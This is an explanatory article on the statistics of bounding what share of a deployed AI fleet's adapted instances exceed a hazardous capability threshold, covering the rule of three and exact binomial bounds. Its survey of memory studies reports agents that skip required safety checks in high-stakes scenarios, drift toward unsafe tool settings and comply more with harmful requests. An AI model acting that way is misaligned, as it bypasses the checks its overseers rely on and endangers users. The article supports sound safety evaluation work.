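# Sample sizes needed to bound the share of adapted AI instances above a capability threshold

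## Adapted instances, capability thresholds and the share above them

A company that deploys an AI model usually runs many copies of it at once, and the copies can come to differ. One user's assistant accumulates notes about that user. A business customer's copy may carry extra weights that the provider trained on that customer's documents. An adapted instance is one user's or tenant's version of a deployed AI system, changed by its own memory, adapter weights, fine-tuning or continued training. A tenant is a customer organisation that shares the provider's system with others. A fleet is all the adapted instances of one deployed system on a stated date, and N is the number of instances in it.

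AI developers test their models for hazardous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, mostly before release and on the base model. Repeating a long test on a million adapted instances is rarely practical, but a tester can draw a few hundred or a few thousand at random and use the results to bound the share of all instances above the capability threshold. Statisticians have long bounded the share of defective parts in a batch this way, and their formulas apply here with little change. Most mistakes occur earlier, when testers decide which quantity to bound.

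### How copies of one model come to differ

Stored memory is the lightest kind of change and leaves the weights as they were. The system saves notes, summaries or whole transcripts and later puts some of them back into the prompt. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes four places where experience can persist: the text of the current prompt, the model's internal activations, an external store of entries that the system can search and revise, and parameters that keep changing after deployment. The prompt is lost when the session ends, while an external store can grow for months.

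An adapter is a small set of weights added to a base model whose own weights stay frozen. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a layer that used to compute Wx computes Wx + BAx, where W is the frozen matrix and B and A are two thin matrices that training adjusts. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports a median rank of 16 among 7,051 public adapters. Because adapters are this small, an operator can attach hundreds to millions of variants to one base model.

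Some businesses go further and fine-tune all the weights, or continue pre-training on their own data. The results are uneven. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, reports that Thomson Reuters started with simple LoRA fine-tuning and saw the targeted tasks improve while other capabilities deteriorated. Training can also continue while the product is in use. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, describe Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that handles over 400 million requests a day and takes 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy a model and collect the data for its next update. After an update that reaches every user, the fleet a tester sampled in the morning may be gone by the evening, even though the update doesn't make instances differ from one another. The definition of a fleet therefore includes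 a date.

Adaptation changes what an instance can do, as well as its tone and preferences. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents faced tasks that depended on something from an earlier task. They succeeded in 3–10% of cases without that experience, 26–46% with out-of-date experience, and 97–100% with valid experience. *Co-RedTeam* (2026) describes a related effect in a more worrying field, the exploitation of software flaws. An agent that started with an empty memory and recorded its own attempts gradually caught up with agents that had started with curated security notes. The effect is probably growing. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports that Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4 were the first models to gain much from playing the same board game ten times.

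Tests of the base model before release miss much of this. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that developers cannot foresee everything users will build around a model, and that a model which keeps learning could drift from safe into unsafe behaviour.

### What the studies of memory measured

Ordinary, well-meant use can change an agent considerably, at least in the laboratory. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting a stale to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user told it to stop asking, and the agent finished the chore and wrote itself a note. Each chore was paired with six phrasings of the user's reply, for 120 sessions per model. The researchers then loaded the notes into fresh sessions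 with 300 simulated high-stakes scenarios, such as a payment run to an unverified account. Without notes, the two models they studied most closely skipped the required check in fewer than 1% of episodes. With notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in 66–81% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35–58%, depending on the set of scenarios.

Each of those notes in effect creates a small adapted instance, so the design comes close to sampling a fleet. But the published rates are averages over notes. A rate of 80% could mean that every note leads to an unsafe action 80% of the time, or that 80% of the notes always do and the rest never do. If the limit were 90% unsafe actions, no instance would exceed it in the first case, and 80% of instances would in the second.

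In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether users' personal preferences leak into professional work where they don't belong. In 105 scenarios, an agent with memories of a user's traits, such as impatience, had to set a tool's parameters for a task in healthcare, finance or another professional domain. Across eight models, 38–83% of the critical parameters shifted towards a worse setting with such memories, against 5–12% with neutral ones. The researchers had refined each scenario over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible, and they call the benchmark a worst-case stress test. Its figures therefore show how far memory can push an agent, but not how many users have memories that would push it that far.

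The third study bears more directly on differences between instances. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave agents the chat histories of ten personas and then sent the agents harmful requests. The rate of harmful answers was between 15.8% and 243.7% higher than for the same model without memory, depending on the model and the memory software. For GPT-4o, it rose from 14.5% to between 24.5% and 29.3%. These figures are averages over the ten personas. On a harder set of requests, which the researchers phrased to suit each persona, the rate rose most for Deborah, who had lost family and friends and relied on the assistant emotionally. It barely rose for Evan, whose chats were mostly routine.

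These figures are averages or results from scenarios built to cause trouble, and they concern what an agent does more than what it can do. None of them is the share of a real fleet above a capability threshold, and the researchers do not present them as one. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that violations became more frequent as an agent's memory grew, but they explicitly warn against reading the rates from their harder test set as prevalence in deployment. Outsiders could hardly estimate that prevalence from traffic data either, since Kliukovkin found no public record of language-model requests that identifies which adapter served each one.

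### The share p in a fleet of one million

Suppose a company runs an assistant for one million users, each with an adapted instance, so N = 1,000,000. The company is worried about hacking, so it tests instances on 50 break-in tasks in a sealed practice network. It sets the capability threshold, the level above which it would treat an instance as hazardous, at 30 solved tasks. An exceedance is a tested instance that scores above the threshold, here by solving 31 or more tasks. Each tested instance either is an exceedance or is not, so one that solves 31 tasks counts the same as one that solves all 50.

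To test an instance, the company copies it with its memory and adapter, runs the tasks on the copy and then deletes the copy. The test doesn't change the user's own assistant. Al-Tawaha and colleagues similarly used read-only snapshots of an agent's memory.

If the company tested all one million instances, some number K of them would be exceedances. The share above the threshold is

p = K / N.

With K = 1,000, p is 0.001, or 0.1%. p has a definite value for this fleet, test and date, but nobody knows it without testing every instance. The sample is the n instances that the company tests. The draw is random if the company picks from the list of all accounts so that every instance has the same chance of selection, whatever its user does with it. Testing volunteers' instances, or the first thousand accounts on the list, is not a random draw.

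### What p is not

Much of the work on deployed systems concerns the chance that a single query gets a bad response. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), for example, estimates how often a model will misbehave in production traffic. Suppose 1,000 of the million instances can break into networks, and their users ask for this once in 10,000 queries. If all users are equally active, one query in ten million across the fleet leads to a break-in. Bad responses are therefore very rare in the traffic, but p is still 0.1%. Conversely, an assistant that gets facts wrong in 2% of its answers has a poor per-query record in every instance, but p is zero if no instance can solve more than 30 of the tasks.

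The fleet's average capability is just as loose a guide to p. If 999,000 instances solve 5 tasks each and 1,000 solve 45, the average is 5.04 tasks, barely above the 5.00 it would be without those 1,000. A fleet in which every instance solves 28 tasks has a much higher average but a p of zero. Published gains from memory are also averages, so they don't show how many instances crossed the threshold. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports that persistent memory raised agents' success on three business platforms by at most 5.3 percentage points, averaged over tasks. A gain of that size, averaged over a fleet, could mean that every instance improved a little or that 5.3% of them went from failing every task to solving every task.

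The strongest instance's score shows whether p is zero, because if the best instance solves only 30 tasks, no instance exceeds the threshold. If p is above zero, the score gives little information about its size. A single user's assistant might solve all 50 tasks while every other instance solves 30 or fewer, in which case p would be one in a million. Or the best instance might solve only 31 tasks, but 300,000 instances might solve exactly as many, and p would be 30%. Random sampling is also a poor way to find the strongest instance, since a sample of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of containing it. A developer who wants to know the maximum capability does better to build the most capable instance it can and test that.

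### The binomial model and the meaning of a bound

Each random draw from the fleet yields an exceedance with probability p. If the draws are independent, the number X of exceedances among n tested instances follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

The product p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k) is the probability of k exceedances and n − k other results in one particular order, and C(n, k) is the number of possible orders. For p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, the formula gives a 37% chance of no exceedance, 37% of exactly one, 18% of two and 8% of three or more. So a fleet with 1,000 hazardous instances yields a clean sample, one with no exceedance, more than a third of the time.

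The binomial model assumes that draws are independent. A tester does not pick the same instance twice, so each draw slightly changes the remaining pool, but this effect is negligible for a few thousand draws from a million instances. Instances may resemble one another, or even share an adapter, as long as the tester draws each one at random from the whole fleet. The model fails if the tester draws instances in clumps, such as 1,000 from a single tenant. A test that misses some capable instances introduces a separate error.

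This is also why 10,000 prompts to one instance count as one observation, since they all run on the same memory and the same adapter. The tester may learn for certain whether that instance is above the threshold, but learns nothing about the other 999,999. With p = 0.1%, a tester who draws a single instance has a 99.9% chance of getting one below the threshold, however many prompts follow. If the tester draws 10,000 different instances, the chance that all of them are below the threshold is 0.999^10,000, about 1 in 22,000.

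The memory studies treat repeated runs similarly. Liang and colleagues ran 120 episodes per scenario but computed their intervals across scenarios, and Dabas and colleagues first averaged five trials of each scenario. A bound always applies to the kind of unit that the tester sampled. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) applies a one-sided 95% binomial limit to up to 16,384 independent draws, but each draw is a text context with a small alteration. The audited component stays fixed, so the whole audit would count as only n = 1 as evidence about a fleet.

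The tester uses the count X to calculate an upper bound on p, which is the largest share that the test results do not rule out at the chosen confidence level. At 95% confidence, the results rule out a share if a fleet with that share would produce X or fewer exceedances less than 5% of the time. For example, a clean sample of 1,000 does not rule out p = 0.1%, because a fleet with that share would produce a clean sample 37% of the time. It does rule out p = 1%, because a clean sample would then occur only about 4 times in 100,000. The upper bound for a clean sample of 1,000 is therefore between 0.1% and 1%.

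The confidence level is the guaranteed minimum long-run frequency with which a method's bounds hold. If many testers each drew their own random sample from the same fleet and applied the same method at 95% confidence, at least 95% of them would obtain a bound at or above the true p, whatever its value. The rest would draw too few exceedances by chance, and their bounds would be too low. The 95% describes the method, not the probability that p lies below one tester's particular bound. Stating that probability requires a prior distribution for p. The bound is one-sided because the company wants protection only against underestimating how many instances are hazardous.

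## The upper bound when no tested instance exceeds the threshold

For a clean sample of 1,000 instances, the upper bound lies somewhere between 0.1% and 1%. One short equation locates it.

### From a clean sample to 3/n

Each draw from the fleet has a probability of 1 − p of not being an exceedance, so for a clean sample, with k = 0, the binomial formula reduces to

P(clean sample) = (1 − p)^n

The larger p is, the less likely a clean sample becomes. At 95% confidence, the upper bound is the share at which the chance is exactly 5%:

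(1 − p)^n = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/n)

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 1,000, 0.05^(1/1,000) is 0.99701, and the upper bound is 0.299%.

The well-known shortcut comes from taking logarithms of the first line, which gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so np ≈ 2.996 and

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. Both approximations push the result up, so 3/n is conservative, always slightly above the exact bound. The error is small even in small samples. At n = 20, the rule gives 15% and the exact bound is 14% (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*). At other confidence levels, only the constant changes, giving 2.3/n at 90% and 4.6/n at 99%.

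The formula gives an upper bound for any n, but the bound may be too high to be useful when n is small. With n = 1, it is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists an upper bound as the only claim that a clean test supports at any sample size.

### How many clean tests a given bound takes

Solving the same equation for n gives the number of clean tests that brings the bound down to a chosen share p:

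n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05.

| Share to rule out | Clean tests at 95% confidence | Clean tests at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires about 50% more tests, while lowering the upper bound on the share by a factor of ten requires ten times as many. A company with a limited budget will therefore usually need far fewer extra tests to raise its confidence than to lower the bound.

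Testers can also use the table before they start, to choose a sample large enough to catch an instance above the threshold. If 1% of the fleet is above the threshold, 299 random draws have a 95% chance of including at least one such instance. Bland's *Detecting a single event* does this calculation for a 90% chance and gets 229 cases.

Kaur applies the formula to prompts rather than instances and gets the same sample sizes of 299, 2,995 and 29,956. Of the eight public test suites in Kaur's audit, seven have at least 299 items and the largest has 2,100. Finding no harmful answers on one of those seven could therefore rule out a 1% rate of harmful answers, but no suite is large enough to rule out 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.1%, a suite of 520 prompts would produce no harmful answers 59% of the time.

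A fleet requires the same number of tests, but each test takes far more work. For the assistant with a million users, each test has 50 break-in tasks, so ruling out a share of 0.1% takes 149,750 task runs.

Often the budget comes first, and the tester wants to know what a clean sample of that size would be worth:

| Clean sample, n | Upper bound at 95% | Rule of three, 3/n | Upper bound at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
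| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 4.50% |
| 300 | 0.994% | 1% | 1.52% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% | 0.459% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | 0.153% |
| 10,000 | 0.0300% | 0.03% | 0.0460% |

*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, already uses the rule of three to set its number of runs. It estimates that showing an agent does damage in fewer than 1% of runs takes a few hundred runs without damage for each combination tested.

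### Why the bound shrinks as 1/n

When no tested instance exceeds the threshold, quadrupling the sample from 1,000 to 4,000 cuts the upper bound on the share above it by a factor of four, from 0.30% to 0.075%. The same increase in sample size only halves a poll's margin of error. If 30% of voters favour a candidate, the margin falls from about 2.8 percentage points to about 1.4.

For small p, the chance that none of n tested instances exceeds the threshold, (1 − p)^n, is close to e^(−np), so it depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of exceedances. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. The upper bound is therefore always the share at which a tester would expect about three exceedances, which is 3% for a sample of 100 and 0.03% for a sample of 10,000.

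This is consistent with the pollster's square-root law. The standard error of an observed share is √(p(1 − p)/n). In the poll, p stays at 30% however many people answer, so the standard error shrinks as 1/√n. At the upper bound, p is about 3/n, so the standard error is roughly √(3/n²), or 1.7/n.

The faster rate holds only if no tested instance exceeds the threshold, which becomes less likely as the sample grows. If the true share is 0.1%, the chance of finding no instance above the threshold falls from 37% with 1,000 tests to less than 2% with 4,000.

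### Where the rule comes from

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, describes the rule's origin as unknown and dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Louis published a one-page note on the problem in *The American Statistician* in 1981. Hanley and Lippman-Hand's paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* presented the rule to doctors in 1983.

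Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell an example from that paper. Radiologists inject a contrast agent to make tissue visible on a scan. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 0.15% of patients. In a report on a new agent, none of 167 patients has a reaction. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the new agent's risk at 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the standard agent, so the report doesn't show that the new agent is safer.

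The formula for a sample with no reactions shows how weak the report is. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, there would be a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients had a reaction. If it were ten times as risky, the chance would still be 8%. It would take 1,996 patients without a reaction to bring the upper bound down to the old agent's 0.15%.

In 1995, Eypasch and colleagues collected published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder, none of which reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% for the largest series to 12% for the smallest. The researchers therefore called it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend the keyhole technique as the method of choice based on a single series. In 1997, Jovanovic and Levy added a Bayesian version, which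 assumes that every value of p is equally plausible beforehand. It gives a bound of about 3/(n + 1), which for the contrast agent differs from the original only in the fourth decimal place.

### Methods that return an interval of zero width

A tester who doesn't know the rule will probably reach for the textbook confidence interval, which Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, describe as almost universally accepted in practice. It relies on the normal distribution and has the form

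p̂ ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where p̂ is the observed share of exceedances and z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. In a clean sample p̂ is zero, so the term under the root is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0. It does so for ten tested instances just as for ten thousand. The formula takes its measure of uncertainty from the variation within the sample, and a clean sample has none.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out this collapse in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and also measure how the interval performs more generally. They simulated tests of up to 100 questions with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over all rates, and coverage is much worse near 0, where testers of hazardous capabilities work. If p is 0.1% and n is 100, about 90% of samples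 contain no instance above the threshold, and each of them yields an interval from 0 to 0 that misses the true share.

The ordinary bootstrap fails for a similar reason. It measures uncertainty by drawing many new samples of size n from the observed results, with replacement, and checking how much the estimate varies between them. If all n results are "no exceedance", so are all the results in every new sample, and the estimate is zero however many samples are drawn. *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* (2017) describes the same failure for extreme weather that never occurs in a set of climate simulations. *On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size* (2024) shows that as p approaches zero, the probability that the percentile bootstrap interval contains p also falls to zero, at any sample size and any nominal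 confidence level.

The usual formulas fail when no events are observed, and Jovanovic and Zalenski (1997), in *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals*, noted that medical researchers who saw no adverse events commonly reported no confidence interval.

Some repairs add invented observations. The Agresti–Coull interval adds two successes and two failures before applying the textbook formula. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) proposes a bootstrap that pads the sample in the same way, and finds both methods more accurate than the defaults in simulations of 10 to 250 texts. The repair is rather crude when no tested instance exceeds the threshold. With 1,000 such tests, the upper end of the two-sided interval is 0.475% under Agresti–Coull and 0.368% under the exact calculation.

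Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a refined normal approximation, because they find the exact interval wider than necessary. Their advice is reasonable for an ordinary benchmark, where the true rate could be anywhere and some misses are tolerable, but poor for someone who needs a guaranteed upper bound after a clean sample. The one-sided Wilson limit for 1,000 clean tests is 0.270%. If 0.28% of the fleet exceeds the threshold, a sample of 1,000 will still be clean 6.1% of the time, and the limit will then be too low.

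The exact bound, by contrast, cannot be lowered without breaking the 95% guarantee. If a method gave an upper bound below 0.299% after 1,000 clean tests, the fleet's true share could still lie between that bound and 0.299%. A fleet with such a share would produce 1,000 clean tests more than 5% of the time, so the method's bound would fall below the true share more often than the guarantee allows.

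### One-sided and two-sided limits

Statistical software often prints a larger upper limit than 3/n for a clean sample because the usual exact 95% interval is two-sided, with a 2.5% risk of missing the true value at each end. The upper limit therefore solves (1 − p)^n = 0.025 rather than 0.05, which gives about 3.7/n because ln 0.025 is −3.69. Bland uses this convention and gives upper limits of 3.6% for 100 clean cases and 0.37% for 1,000.

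If none of 1,000 tested instances exceeds the threshold, the 95% upper limit on the share above it is 0.299% for a one-sided interval and 0.368% for a two-sided one. Both are correct, but 0.368% is also a one-sided bound with 97.5% confidence.

For the company with the hacking-prone assistant, which worries only about underestimating the share, the one-sided limit is the right one. Using the two-sided figure is safe but costs 23% more tests for the same bound. Ruling out 1% takes 368 clean tests instead of 299. (Bland's figure of 350 comes from a table rounded to two digits, where a limit of 1.05% appears as 0.010.)

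The opposite mistake, labeling a one-sided bound as two-sided, overstates the evidence. *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system* (2026) applies 3/n to its zero counts and labels the results two-sided 95% bounds. An upper limit of 3/n has a 5% risk of being too low, twice the 2.5% implied by the label. A developer who publishes a bound should state n, the confidence level and whether the bound is one-sided or two-sided, because readers can't recover these from the percentage.

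### How people misread 3/n

Finding no instance above the threshold doesn't show that p is zero. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, avoids this mistake with a rule fixed in advance. Its check for false alarms found none among 20 components, from which it computed an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. The check passed only because this limit was below the tolerance of 20%. With a tolerance of 10%, the same count would have failed.

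Even if 29,956 instances are tested and none exceeds the threshold, the share of the fleet above it, p, could still be just under 0.01%. Proving that p is zero requires testing every instance in the fleet.

A subtler error is to treat 3/n as an estimate of p. If no instance in the fleet is above the threshold, a tester who samples 100 instances gets an upper bound of 3% and one who samples 10,000 gets 0.03%, entirely because their sample sizes differ. Eypasch and colleagues note that in surgery, a higher upper limit from a small series doesn't mean that the operation is more dangerous in that series.

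This confusion can arise in drug safety, where regulatory guidance has companies use the rule of three to assign a frequency to a side effect first seen after a drug has gone on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make the effect look more common than it is. If a trial of 3,000 patients had no cases, the assigned frequency would be 1 in 1,000, even if the true rate were one in a million.

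The most persistent misreading is that p has a 95% probability of lying below 3/n. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (2026), a systematic review, found misunderstandings of confidence intervals in every population studied, including people with long experience. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list this misreading among the common fallacies. Morey and colleagues (2016), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, avoid it by distinguishing a confidence procedure, which has a long-run success rate, from a confidence interval, which is one fixed result of that procedure.

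The distinction can change the answer substantially. Suppose a regulator tests 100 instances from each of 1,000 fleets, and calls a sample clean if no instance exceeds the threshold. A clean sample gives an upper bound of 2.95%. The true share is 4% in 990 of the fleets and zero in the other 10. A fleet with a share of 4% has a 1.7% chance of producing a clean sample, so about 17 of the 990 will produce one, as will all 10 fleets with a share of zero. Of these roughly 27 clean samples, about 17, or nearly two thirds, come from fleets whose true share is above the bound.

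The method failed for only 17 of the 1,000 fleets, so its guarantee holds. But among the fleets with clean samples, the probability that p is below the bound is 37%. If the proportions were reversed, with 990 harmless fleets and 10 at 4%, it would be above 99.9%. The test results are the same in both cases, but the probabilities differ because the mix of fleets differs, and the confidence level doesn't take that mix into account.

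If none of 1,000 sampled instances exceeds the threshold, a careful evaluator would therefore write, "If 0.3% or more of the fleet were above the threshold, a random sample of this size would have included at least one such instance at least 95% of the time."

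## The upper bound when a few tested instances exceed the threshold

Suppose the company tests 1,000 instances and one exceeds the threshold by solving 31 tasks. The rule of three no longer applies, because it requires a sample with no exceedances, but the reasoning behind it still does. The upper bound is still the largest share that the results don't rule out. It is now higher because a large share is more likely to produce at most one exceedance than to produce none.

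### The Clopper–Pearson upper bound

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the general method in 1934. If x of n tested instances exceed the threshold, the upper bound at 95% confidence is the share p at which a random sample would contain x or fewer exceedances exactly 5% of the time:

P(X ≤ x) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k) = 0.05, summed over k = 0, 1, …, x

With x = 0, only the first term is left, and the equation is the familiar (1 − p)^n = 0.05. One exceedance in 1,000 tests adds a second term:

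(1 − p)^1,000 + 1,000 · p · (1 − p)^999 = 0.05

We can find p by trial and error, since no simple formula gives it here. At p = 0.4% the left side is 9.1%, so the results don't rule out that share. At p = 0.5% it is 4.0%, which is low enough to rule that share out. The left side equals 5% at p = 0.473%, which is the upper bound. A sample of the same size with no exceedances gives a bound of 0.299%, so the single exceedance raises it by 58%.

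Software avoids the search. The binomial sum equals a tail area of the beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1, and Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, uses this to write the bound as a quantile:

upper bound = 95th percentile of Beta(x + 1, n − x)

For one exceedance in 1,000 tests, that is Beta(2, 999), and the spreadsheet formula BETA.INV(0.95, 2, 999) returns 0.00473. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) uses the same one-sided form to decide which inputs a simple model may handle in place of one that needs more computation. If the simple model did unacceptably worse on none of 300 trial inputs, the upper bound on the share of such failures is 0.76% at 90% confidence.

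### A shortcut for small shares

When p is small and n is large, the count approximately follows the Poisson distribution, which depends only on λ = np, the expected number of exceedances. The equation becomes

e^(−λ) · (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^x/x!) = 0.05

Since the equation no longer contains n, it needs to be solved for λ only once for each x. *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution* (2025) describes this solution as the standard upper limit for a count. Dividing it by n gives the bound on the share.

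| Exceedances, x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerator | 3.00 | 4.74 | 6.30 | 7.75 | 9.15 | 10.51 |

Two exceedances in 5,000 tests, for example, give 6.30/5,000, or 0.126%. The first exceedance adds 1.74 to the numerator, and the fifth adds only 1.36. Like the rule of three, the shortcut slightly overestimates the bound. For three exceedances in 300 tests, it gives 2.58%, while the exact bound is 2.56%.

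| Exceedances, x | Upper bound, n = 300 | Upper bound, n = 3,000 | Tests needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.994% | 0.0998% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.57% | 0.158% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.08% | 0.210% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.56% | 0.258% | 773 |

A large sample with a few exceedances can be better evidence of a low share above the threshold than a small sample with none. Three exceedances in 3,000 tests give an upper bound of 0.258%, about a quarter of the bound from 300 tests with no exceedances. A company that reported only the number of hazardous instances it found, without the sample size, would give readers the opposite impression.

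The last column holds only if the tester fixed n in advance. A tester who plans 299 tests, finds one instance above the threshold and then continues to 473 has had two chances to reach a bound of 1%, so the confidence level is below 95%.

### Why the bound is usually higher than it needs to be

Statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson method exact, which is a little misleading because its coverage, the long-run frequency with which the bound is at or above the true share, is at least 95% but usually higher. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) explains that the word refers to using the exact binomial distribution instead of an approximation. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026), which extends the method from yes-or-no results to graded scores, uses "exact" to mean that coverage is guaranteed at every sample size, not only in the limit of very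 large ones.

The excess arises because exceedances come in whole numbers. With 1,000 tests, the bound can only be 0.299%, 0.473%, 0.628% and so on. If the true share is 0.45%, the bound is too low only when the sample has no exceedances, which happens 1.1% of the time, so coverage is 98.9%. If the true share is just above 0.473%, a sample with one exceedance also gives a bound that is too low, and coverage drops to 95%. Coverage then rises again until the share reaches 0.628%.

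Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly (2021) plot this saw-tooth pattern for samples of 20 in *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*. Bounds with nominal 97.5% confidence commonly have coverage above 98.5%, and sometimes above 99.5%. Garthwaite and colleagues add that the excess becomes negligible in large samples, so there is little reason to look for an alternative there.

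That is true when the share stays fixed as the sample grows, but not for rare capabilities, where even a huge sample may contain only a few exceedances. In *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, McGrath and Burke (2023) calculated coverage for a true share of one in a million and a sample of ten million. The expected count is only ten, and the two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval still has 97.5% coverage.

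### Wilson, mid-P and Jeffreys bounds

Three common alternatives give lower bounds by accepting that coverage will sometimes fall below 95%. The Wilson method uses a normal approximation, but takes the standard error at each candidate share and not at the observed one, so it doesn't collapse when x is zero. The mid-P method changes the Clopper–Pearson equation by counting only half the probability of the observed result:

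P(X < x) + ½ · P(X = x) = 0.05

The Jeffreys method is a Bayesian calculation with a Beta(½, ½) prior. Brown and colleagues point out that its upper limit equals the Clopper–Pearson limit calculated with x − ½ exceedances instead of x, which makes it lower than the Clopper–Pearson limit for x.

The table below gives one-sided 95% upper bounds for 1,000 tests. Its last column gives the chance that no tested instance exceeds the threshold, which makes the bound too low, when the true share is just above the method's bound for x = 0.

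| Method | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.299% | 0.473% | 0.628% | 0.774% | 5.0% |
| Wilson | 0.270% | 0.447% | 0.603% | 0.748% | 6.7% |
| Mid-P | 0.230% | 0.411% | 0.568% | 0.714% | 10.0% |
| Jeffreys | 0.192% | 0.390% | 0.552% | 0.702% | 14.7% |

When no tested instance exceeds the threshold, the mid-P bound equals the Clopper–Pearson bound at 90% confidence, and the Jeffreys bound equals it at about 85%. A company that prefers the lower figure can report the Clopper–Pearson bound and state the lower confidence level.

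The alternatives look much better on average. Garthwaite and colleagues computed coverage for samples of 50, averaged over all true shares above each method's clean-sample bound. Average coverage for nominal 95% bounds was 96.6% for Clopper–Pearson, 95.2% for mid-P, 94.9% for Wilson and 94.8% for Jeffreys. Thulin calculates that in large samples the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, which guarantees its coverage, lies on average about 1/(2n) further from the true share than the Jeffreys bound, or 0.05 percentage points for 1,000 tests. With three or fewer exceedances, the gap is somewhat larger, between 0.07 and 0.11 points.

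### Guaranteed coverage or average coverage

Brown and colleagues call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and a poor choice in practice, unless the user insists on a guarantee. Thulin reports that many recent papers agree. They argue that a 95% confidence level should describe average coverage over the possible values of p, because the worst case may occur at a value that nobody cares about, typically close to 0 or 1. Bootstrap and many other common methods also reach their stated level only approximately.

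Two replies printed with the paper by Brown and colleagues object. George Casella insists that an interval must maintain its stated confidence, without compromise: "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta reject the premise that too much coverage is as bad as too little. They write that anyone hiring a fortune teller would prefer one who does better than expected to one who falls short of the advertised accuracy.

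Corcoran and Mehta also recommend two other exact intervals, which keep the guarantee and are shorter than Clopper–Pearson's. These intervals are two-sided, and they are shorter because they divide the permitted error unevenly between the two ends. A one-sided bound has only one end, so it can't be shortened this way. Garthwaite and colleagues note that Clopper–Pearson has the shortest average length of any method that keeps the guarantee, both for one-sided intervals and for two-sided intervals with equal tails.

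The case for judging methods by their average coverage is weak for a fleet. An average over all shares from 0 to 100% gives 99% of its weight to shares above 1%, but the company needs a reliable bound near zero, where the approximate methods can do badly. Thulin found that, with 250 observations, the lowest coverage of two-sided 95% intervals at any share between 1% and 99% was about 88% for Jeffreys and 93% for Wilson. With 2,000 observations, neither exceeded 94%.

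Widening an approximate interval until it meets the guarantee does not help either. In Thulin's example, a Jeffreys interval adjusted this way needs 186 more observations than Clopper–Pearson for the same expected length. Thulin also remarks that the binomial model is unusually trustworthy. The count is binomial if the tester draws instances at random, whereas most statistical models are approximations, so their exact guarantees mean less than they seem to.

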